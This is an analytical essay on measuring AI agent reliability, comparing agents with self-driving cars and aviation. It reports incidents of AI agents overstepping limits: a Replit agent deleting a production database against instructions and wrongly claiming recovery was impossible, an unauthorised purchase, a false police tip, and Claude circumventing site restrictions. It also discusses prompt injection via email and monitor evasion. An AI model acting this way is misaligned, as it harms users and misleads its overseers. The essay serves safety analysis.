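The airline tasks take an agent a few minutes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studies longer work, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR bases this length on the average time of people who completed the task, and models fail only by submitting a wrong answer.

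*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The figure for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the rest.

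A 50% horizon measures capability. At that task length, an agent fails half the time, which is too often for it to be left unsupervised with anything important. Horizons at 80% are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (tdo, 2025), gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the two horizons have grown at about the same pace, so the gap between them isn't closing. It also reports that METR rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not legitimately solved the task.

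Later models are harder to place on this scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to be substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgment mainly on the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

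The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. It consists of freelance projects that clients had paid for, and an agent succeeds on a project if judges consider its result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

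This standard is stricter than requiring a correct database entry, and work that fails it may still be usable after some changes. But a client who hired Fable 5.2 and didn't check its work would usually receive something worse than a professional would produce. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

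### Has each nine cost the same?

Karpathy claimed of self-driving that each additional nine of reliability takes as much work as the last. METR's trend allows a rough test of that claim, though in calendar time rather than work. Metavert puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, at about 129 days since 2023.

Suppose an agent makes errors at a constant rate throughout a task. If its 50% horizon is H, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

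0.5^(t/H)

For tasks much shorter than H, the failure rate is then close to 0.69 × t/H. Adding a nine of reliability on a task of fixed length means cutting that rate to a tenth, so H has to grow tenfold. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months.

GPT-5's results suggest this is too optimistic. The formula would give it an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. With the slope implied by GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, each nine after the second takes about 4.1 doublings, or 17 months.

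Both versions give a constant time per nine, as Karpathy's rule would predict if developers did the same amount of work each month. That time is also shorter than in his experience at Tesla, where two or three nines in five years works out at 20 to 30 months each. This somewhat supports Patel's view that agents could improve faster than cars did. However, the estimate assumes that the trend at 50% and 80% also holds at 99% and beyond, where METR has too few tasks to check. Also, if companies spend more on each new model, later nines take more work even if they take the same time.

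The results measured since Karpathy spoke in October 2025 mostly concern progress toward the first nine, a 90% success rate. The table counts progress in nines, where cutting the failure rate to a tenth of its earlier value counts as 1.

| Comparison | Failure rate | Time between them | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | 39.7% to 20.5% | 4 months | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ-bench | 28.2% to 17.9% | 11 months | 0.20 |
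| Best agent on the Remote Labor Index | 97.5% to 58.7% | 13 months | 0.22 |

The Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixteenfold. That is a large gain in what agents can do, but it is less than a quarter of a nine in reliability, which is the measure that matters for removing a supervisor. None of these agents succeeds 90% of the time, so the results are not evidence for or against a claim about the effort needed to get from 99% to 99.9%.

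### Failures per hour in driving, aviation and agent work

The table gives each rate in failures per hour of operation so that the three fields can be compared. The conversions use an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour for cars, as Kalra and Paddock did, and an assumed two minutes per task for agents, about the time that the τ²-Bench leaderboard gives for recent Claude models. The driving figures are the California disengagement count, Waymo's own crash record and the human fatal crash rate from Teoh and colleagues.

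| Event | Original rate | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 fails a τ-bench task | 20.5% of runs | 6 | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 breaks a rule on τ-bench | 6.4% of runs | 2 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fails a 12-hour software task | 50% of tasks | 0.04 per hour of human work | 24 hours of human work |
| A Waymo test car switches to human driving (2025) | 1 per 19,234 miles | 0.0013 | 770 hours |
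| The shop's refund agent pays the wrong person, at its limit | 1 per 100,000 refunds | 0.0003 | 3,300 hours |
| A driverless Waymo car is in an injury crash | 0.67 per million miles | 0.000017 | 59,000 hours |
| A human driver is in a fatal crash | 0.022 per million miles | 0.00000055 | 1.8 million hours |
| One catastrophic failure condition occurs, at aviation's limit | 1 per billion flight hours | 0.000000001 | 1 billion hours |

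GPT-5.5 fails a task about six billion times as often as aviation allows a single catastrophic failure condition to occur, but the two rates aren't fairly comparable because the events differ so much in severity. A failed τ-bench task might leave a passenger in the wrong seat. A disengagement usually harms nobody, because the test driver has taken over. A catastrophic failure can kill everyone on an airliner. A fair comparison needs events of similar severity, such as an agent's wrong payments and the shop's limit on them.

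The rows also come from different kinds of evidence. Waymo's cars drove in real traffic, where most miles are uneventful, while the agents faced tasks that researchers chose to be difficult. The refund and aviation rows are limits rather than measurements. The Claude Opus 4.6 row uses a different unit because METR measures tasks by how long they take a human. If the model finished a 12-hour task in one hour, its failure rate per hour of operation would be 0.5 instead of 0.04.

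Speed causes a similar problem in the other agent rows. If GPT-5.5 worked twice as fast and failed equally often per task, its failures per hour would double, although each customer would be no worse off. An hour of driving or flying exposes people to a fairly stable amount of risk, but an agent can do one task or a thousand in an hour. The shop is therefore better off counting failures per refund. If every rule that GPT-5.5 broke had been a payment to the wrong person, its rate of 6.4% would be about 6,400 times the shop's limit.

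## Do open-ended tasks break the comparison?

Counting failures per refund makes sense because refunds are much alike. Companies also sell agents that will attempt almost anything a person can do at a computer, and the methods from driving and aviation suit those agents less well. These methods assume that designers can state the operating conditions, that units of exposure are similar, that someone knows how often people fail at the same work, that someone notices failures, that the system can stop safely, and that failures are accidental.

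### Listing the conditions

A robotaxi company can write down the design domain of its cars, and an aircraft maker can work out what happens if the brakes, the hydraulics or the displays fail. The designers of an agent with a web browser and a shell have no such starting point. A shell runs any command typed into it, whether the command copies a file or erases the disk, so a list of the agent's tools is little help in predicting what could go wrong.

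Rabanser and colleagues mention an unauthorised purchase by Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking him to confirm.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, described a related problem for self-driving cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). If failures come from very many rare situations, engineers who fix each failure after it appears may never make the car safe enough. The table applies his argument to two agents that start with the same failure rate. The numbers are illustrative and assume that each agent fails on every unusual request.

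| | Agent facing 10 kinds of unusual request | Agent facing 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind arises | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 10 million tasks |
| Failure rate at the start | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures in 30,000 test tasks | About 30 | About 30 |
| Kinds the developers find and fix | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
| Failure rate afterwards | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 1,003 |

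The same month of testing is enough to fix nearly all of the first agent's failures but almost none of the second's. Roads also present many rare situations, but an agent with a browser can encounter far more.

The best reply is that designers can limit what an agent does even if they can't foresee what people will ask of it. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account, an automated login with a few narrow permissions. They want separate software to enforce the limits so the agent can't waive them.

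This brings the problem much closer to aviation's. Aviation engineers list failure conditions by their effects, so they don't need to know every possible cause. A refund tool that takes an order number and an amount can refund the wrong order, refund the wrong amount, pay twice or fail to pay. The shop can list those effects without anticipating every strange request that might cause them.

Restricting an AI system's permissions is less effective when the harm comes from what it says. A chatbot that can only answer questions has about as few permissions as any AI system, but Air Canada's gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which no restriction on tools would have prevented.

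### Comparing one task with another

Tasks vary far more than miles do. A general assistant might spend ten seconds checking a calendar, where the worst outcome could be a missed meeting, and then several hours preparing a tax return, where it could be a large fine. Miles also differ in risk. Waymo's human benchmark has more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

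A long clean record can therefore be weak evidence about the tasks that matter. Suppose an owner is deciding whether to trust an assistant with a savings account. The assistant has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure, but only 50 of them were bank transfers. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate across all tasks, but about 6% on the rate for transfers, because that limit is based on only 50 tasks.

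Developers can respond by counting transfers, sent messages, file deletions and other actions separately. Each type of action then needs its own evidence. Someone who makes 50 transfers a year would take 60 years to reach the 3,000 needed to support a limit of one failure in 1,000. Developers can pool records from many users, much as Waymo pools data from its cars, but the pooled failure rate may not apply to a user whose transfers are unusual.

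Open-ended work also makes it harder to agree on what a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency partly by whether an agent takes the same steps each time. They consider this measure valuable when someone has to audit the process, but suggest leaving it out for creative work, where variety may be welcome. Competent people can also disagree about whether a market report is good enough, but they would seldom disagree about whether a car had hit a wall.

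### How often people get office work wrong

Governments record road crashes, but hardly anyone records routine office errors, such as attaching the wrong file. Medicine has better figures than most fields. In *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies* (2003), Flynn, Barker and Carnahan found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions at American pharmacies, or 1.7%. They judged five of those errors clinically important, or about one in 900 prescriptions.

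That is a usable human benchmark, with a severity, a rate and a unit. A dispensing system would need to fill about 2,700 prescriptions without an important error to show that it was no worse. But five errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and pharmacies have changed since 2003.

Error rates also differ greatly between tasks that sound alike. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pooled studies of clinical research data. People who typed in data once got 0.29% of entries wrong, while people who first had to find the information in medical records got 6.57% wrong, more than 20 times as many. A developer therefore can't rely on a single error rate for "office work" and has to find or measure the rate for the particular job.

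The shop can do this for itself. Its staff handled refunds before the agent did, so an accountant can audit 3,000 of their old cases under the same rules as the agent's cases. For a request such as "sort out my insurance", there may be no old cases to audit.

### Failures that nobody notices

People nearly always notice a serious crash, but they may not notice an agent's mistake, because a wrong entry in a database looks much like a right one.

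On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

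Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police in the second week of October, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The police had not known about the tip until then, and called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

The spam filter limited the harm, but it also left people outside Anthropic with no reason to investigate. If Anthropic had calculated a failure rate in August, it would not have included the false tip. Few known failures can mean that an agent rarely fails or that few people are looking for failures.

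Hospitals have the same difficulty. When Flynn and colleagues compared ways of finding medication errors in 36 hospitals and nursing facilities, trained observers detected 300 of 457 confirmed errors, while staff incident reports contained just one.

The damage also grows the longer errors go unnoticed. If the refund agent makes ten wrong payments a day, the shop has ten to correct when somebody notices on the first evening, but 720 when nobody notices for 72 days.

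Customers will report some of the shop's errors. Someone whose refund never arrives will write again, but someone who receives it twice may keep quiet. Bookkeepers have long caught such errors by comparing the bank statement with the order records. If the shop does this every night, it will find double payments and wrong amounts whether or not anyone complains. The comparison won't reveal a refund that followed every rule but went to someone who had lied about a broken kettle.

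Written work is harder to check this way. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court. A reader could find these errors only by looking up the sources.

### What counts as a safe stop

A driverless car in trouble can usually pull over. The engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, pointed out in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that stopped cars have blocked traffic and emergency vehicles. Still, a stopped car is normally safer than one that keeps driving when its software can't interpret its surroundings.

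An agent may do damage before anyone can stop it. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming tools company. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the agent deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. The database held records on more than 1,200 business executives.

Switching the agent off at that point would not have brought the records back. Lemkin recovered them by restoring an earlier version of the database, which the agent had told him was impossible. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. This is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction because it would prevent an agent working on a test database from damaging a live one.

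Halting, undoing and restoring are useful in different circumstances.

| Remedy | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the agent | It has not yet acted, or a half-finished job does no harm | The damage has already happened |
| Undoing the action | Another party can reverse it, such as a bank recalling a payment | The recipient has spent the money or read the message |
| Restoring a backup | The damage affects only stored data | The agent can delete the backup, or has also changed something outside |

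Restoring a backup can create new errors. If the shop backs up its records once a day, a restoration loses 12 hours of changes on average, or about 5,000 refunds. The bank has already paid those customers, but if their requests appear open, the refund agent may pay them all again.

The shop can give itself more time by holding each refund for an hour before sending the money. Halting the agent is then much like pulling over, because staff can cancel any refunds still waiting. The agent can also stop before it acts. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success if a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This option isn't available when a task requires immediate and permanent action, but little office work does.

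### Hostile inputs

Most drivers try to avoid crashes. Some people do interfere with driverless cars, and in 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised several by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. But criminals have much more to gain from confusing a software agent that controls money than from confusing a robotaxi.

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't cover deliberate fraud. Suppose each new wording of a false claim has a one in 1,000 chance of fooling the refund agent. If the attempts are independent, a thief who tries 3,000 different wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The arithmetic is the same as in the zero-failure rule. Once the thief finds a wording that works, they can use it in every claim.

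Rabanser and colleagues score reliability under natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks, so a high score is no evidence that an agent can resist fraud.

Testers hired to attack the agent can only report how well it resisted the attacks they thought of. The shop benefits more from making attempts harder and limiting how much a thief gains from each success. If the shop sends a customer's account to staff after three rejected claims, the thief needs about 1,000 accounts to make 3,000 attempts.

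### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. These failures were neither accidents in the usual sense nor attacks. Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

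*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the permitted targets, actions and network limits more clearly. But it acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines training with automated checks.

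How often an agent tries to work around restrictions depends on how often it meets them. Suppose the refund agent meets a block in 1% of tasks and tries to get around it in 2% of those cases. That is one attempt in 5,000 tasks. If the shop tightens the agent's permissions and it meets a block in 20% of tasks, the rate rises to one attempt in 250, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

Tighter limits on an agent's permissions prevent harm when separate software enforces them, but they also give the agent more occasions to look for a way around them. Testers should therefore block some tasks on purpose and count how many workarounds the agent attempts per blocked task.

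*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much the conditions matter. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which could still mean up to 1,000 circumventions in ten million responses. In coding tests designed to provoke destructive actions, where the testers had written the start of the model's response, it acted destructively 18–25% of the time. The two figures measure different behaviours, so their ratio is not meaningful, but someone who had seen only the first could badly underestimate what the model might do in an unusual situation.

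### What driving experts conclude about AI

People who use driving to discuss AI in general disagree about the lesson. Cummings treats self-driving cars as a warning. She argues that these cars and language models rely on statistical guesses rather than judgement, so both can fail in ways that are hard to predict.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who worked on the reliability study with Rabanser, treat the history of driving more as a guide to how quickly AI spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI spreads slowly through work where safety matters, with self-driving cars as one example. The reliability study also assumes that researchers can usefully measure an agent's failures, at least under ordinary conditions.

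Waymo's later record counts against the most pessimistic reading of Cummings. Its software makes statistical guesses and nobody can predict each failure, yet its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. But Waymo achieved this within a stated design domain and after years of testing, so her warning still applies to an agent deployed without either.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Koopman argues that a lower average crash rate is not enough. A self-driving car must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, and must not drive in a way that would be negligent in a person. The same objection applies to agents. A refund agent could make fewer errors than the staff overall while wrongly refusing most customers who write poor English. The shop should not accept such an agent, but the average error rate would hide the problem.

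### Two agents compared

The payment system now enforces four limits on the shop's refund agent. The agent can refund only the shop's own orders, only to the card used for payment, only once per order, and never more than the price paid or $200, whichever is lower. Staff handle all other refunds. The second agent is a general assistant with full access to its owner's email, files and bank account.

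| Assumption | Refund agent with a spending cap | General assistant with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Designers can state the conditions | Yes: one tool and one kind of request | No: anything the owner asks for |
| Tasks are comparable | Mostly | From checking a calendar to buying a house |
| A human benchmark exists | The shop can audit its staff's old refunds | Not for most requests |
| Failures come to light | Nightly bookkeeping finds most wrong payments | Many leave nothing to compare |
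| The agent can stop safely | It holds the refund and passes the case to staff | Only if it has not yet sent, signed or deleted anything |
| Failures are accidental | Customers may cheat, but each order limits their gain | Anyone who can email the owner can attack |

The shop can set the refund agent's threshold at one undeserved refund per 1,000. At 10,000 refunds a day, that rate would cost the shop at most $2,000 daily. The shop can audit 3,000 refunds to test whether the agent meets the threshold, and compare the agent's error rate with that of its own staff.

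A separate cap limits losses from fraud. If refunds normally total $300,000 a day, the payment system can stop the agent when the total reaches $360,000. On a normal day, even a trick that spread rapidly among customers could then cost about $60,000 before staff stepped in. The shop can estimate this loss without knowing how likely such a trick is.

The limits don't solve every problem. For example, if a woman returns a gift her former husband bought, the refund goes to his card. But the shop can identify gift orders in advance and send them to staff, much as a robotaxi company keeps its cars out of snow.

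A threshold for the general assistant is hard even to write, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the task. One failure in 1,000 tasks would be excellent for calendar entries but unacceptable for house purchases. The most severe failures could empty the owner's savings or send private documents to a stranger, and nobody could estimate how often to expect them from a record of ordinary errands.

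Suppose an assistant's owner receives 50 emails a day, and one in 1,000 contains hidden instructions meant to take control of the assistant. That is about 18 attacks a year from email alone. If the assistant has a 99% chance of resisting each one, there is still a 17% chance that at least one succeeds within the year. The chance would be higher if attackers learned from their failures.

The owner could let the assistant read everything but limit its payments to existing suppliers, up to $200 a month, and require it to ask before emailing anyone new. Each of those permissions resembles the refund agent's, and the owner could set a reliability threshold for each. But the assistant could then no longer buy a house or switch insurers by itself, and the owner may have given it full access so that it could do such things.

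## What changes when every copy can fail at once?

The refund agent's threshold of one undeserved refund per 1,000 limits how often it may fail on average, but not how many failures may happen on the same day. If a shop runs hundreds of copies of the agent, they all use the same model, instructions and order database, so whatever causes one copy to fail can also cause the others to fail. Engineers call such failures correlated, meaning they tend to happen together because they share a cause.

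### Two calculations

Suppose the shop runs two checks on every payment, and each misses one error in 1,000. If the misses are independent, one error in a million gets past both. Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that makes both fail, such as a wrong price in a database they both read. Then one error in 10,000 gets through because of the shared cause alone (1/1,000 × 1/10). Together, the checks miss about 100 times as many errors as they would if their misses were independent.

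| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the checks fail independently, adding a third reduces misses a thousandfold. But if a tenth of the misses share a cause that makes the third check fail too, adding it does almost nothing, and removing the shared cause would help more.

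The second calculation assumes that a company runs 10,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. The table compares agents that fail independently with identical agents that all fail together.

| | Independent agents | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 failures | None, or 10,000 |
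| How often all 10,000 fail on one day | Never, in practice | About once in 27 years |

Both companies meet the same threshold per agent. One needs someone to handle a failure on most days. The other will probably go years without a failure, but it has a 31% chance of losing every agent at once within a decade.

Testing more copies doesn't show how often they would all fail at once. Ten thousand agents that work for a year without a failure provide 3.65 million agent-days of evidence, but only 365 days on which a shared cause could have appeared. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the whole fleet fails at most once in 10,000 days would take 30,000 days without a fleet-wide failure, or 82 years. A developer can simulate unusual days much faster, but only the kinds that someone has thought of.

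### How aviation looks for shared causes

Aviation's one-in-a-billion calculations multiply the failure rates of a part and its backup, so they can be badly wrong when a single cause can disable both. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems. Two of these were backups, but pipes from all three ran through the tail. More than 100 people died in the crash landing.

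Manufacturers therefore do a common-cause analysis. They inspect each zone of the aircraft for systems that one fire or leak could damage together. They also study outside hazards such as bird strikes, and look for parts, software or human mistakes that supposedly separate systems share. The FAA's examples of shared causes include a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in design or maintenance. The agency also asks manufacturers to consider cascading failures, in which one failure sets off others.

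Physically separating the copies protects against fires and leaks, but not against a design mistake, which is present in every copy. Some aircraft therefore carry backups of a different design. On the Airbus A320, two computers normally control the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. If both fail, three other computers with different processors and separately written software can take over the elevators.

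### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Different designs help only to the extent that they fail on different occasions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test cases.

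Of the 27 program versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. On some cases, eight versions failed together. Some parts of the problem were harder to get right, so programmers who worked independently still wrote versions that failed on the same cases.

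The programmers were students solving one small problem, so the factor of ten may not apply to an airliner's computers. A majority vote among several versions could still fail less often than a typical single version. But the experiment ruled out multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs on the assumption that programs by different authors fail independently.

### The Airbus recall

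On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 near Tampa, Florida, lost altitude without a command from its crew. According to a notice from French investigators relayed in Sieker's *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, the episode lasted four or five seconds, and the autopilot apparently stayed on and corrected it. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

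The vulnerability was in one version of the elevator and aileron computer running one version of its software. AirInsight reported that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. European and American regulators issued emergency orders, and fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification when Flying published *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

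A short incident on one aircraft thus cast doubt on thousands of others. The A320's backup computers, though different in design, did not remove that doubt, because backups protect more reliably against a computer that stops working than against one that sends a wrong command before anything detects the fault. Radiation corrupts data at random, so even a strong solar storm would probably not have caused the fault on every aircraft at once. But it would have raised the risk for all those in the air at the same time, and a failure rate averaged over quiet days would not have shown that increase.

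In the recall, Airbus and the airlines could find and fix the affected aircraft quickly because they had records of the hardware and software on each one. A company whose agents run on several versions of a model, with prompts that different teams have edited, may not be able to find and fix the affected agents as quickly.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals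 that day.

The table combines the accounts that Waymo and the city later gave to California's utilities regulator.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars handle them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
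| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car then delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Some accounts exaggerated the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo (2026) told the regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The 1,500 figure is therefore a count of stops, about two per car. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the other 63 or so. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

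The effects on emergency services were serious even with the lower count. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A Waymo car also blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but acknowledged that it couldn't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

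The stalled cars would not add to a crash rate unless something hit them. The average number of cars per remote worker is just as uninformative about such a day, because it doesn't reflect when the requests arrive.

A support staff large enough for cars that have separate problems can be far too small when every car has the same one. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, at random, and the staff can answer 1,000 requests an hour. The hourly total would typically vary by only about 28 either way, so the staff would almost never fall behind. Now suppose a blackout makes every car ask for help after every 20 minutes of driving. Requests would arrive faster than the staff could answer them, and the queue would grow until each car waited about 28 minutes per answer. At any moment, more than half the fleet would be standing still.

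Philip Koopman, whose work on rare failures came up earlier, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, put more of the blame on how the industry designs its systems. He noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to untangle if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. He also wrote that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE Level 3. Both criticisms seem right. Each car followed a cautious rule that made sense for one car, but nobody had limited how many cars could follow it at once.

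Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. This removes much of the surge, but it creates a new shared dependency, because a mistaken blackout message would reach every car in the region.

The cause can also lie inside the company. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, China, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). China suspended new permits for self-driving cars a few weeks later.

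### How often different models make the same mistake

A shop might hope to avoid such failures by using models from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different those models are. They compared the answers to multiple-choice questions given by 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and by 349 on another, run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

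| Leaderboard | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying a second model from another supplier may therefore add less variety than the shop expects, especially if both are among the best available.

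*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more agreement. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models can outvote a better one even when their errors are independent, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

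Some of the apparent agreement comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. On seven, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and the study traced that agreement to flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, models that share a correct answer appear to share a mistake. But a few bad questions could hardly account for the gap between 60% and 33%.

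Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each use a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants to interview. If 20 employers each picked a quarter at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom one model misjudges will also find it harder to get a second opinion.

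### Using one model to review another

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, and a reviewing model answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. The reviewer misses an error only when it makes the same one.

| Reviewer | Also wrong on the agent's 1,000 errors | Gives the same wrong answer | Errors missed |
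|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% error rate | 100 | A third of the time | 33 |
| Finds the same questions hard | 500 | 60% of the time | 300 |
| Always gives the agent's answer | 1,000 | Always | 1,000 |

The 60% comes from Helm, but the 500 is an assumption, because Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question. The second reviewer could have the same overall accuracy as the first, even though it misses nine times as many errors.

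Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The overrating was often worse for models from the judge's own company.

Developers who plant errors to test a reviewer should therefore use mistakes the agent has made. A reviewer may easily catch an absurd refund that an employee invented and still miss a plausible one that fooled the agent. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, but the coding agent had not chosen those commands, so the rate may differ for commands it does choose.

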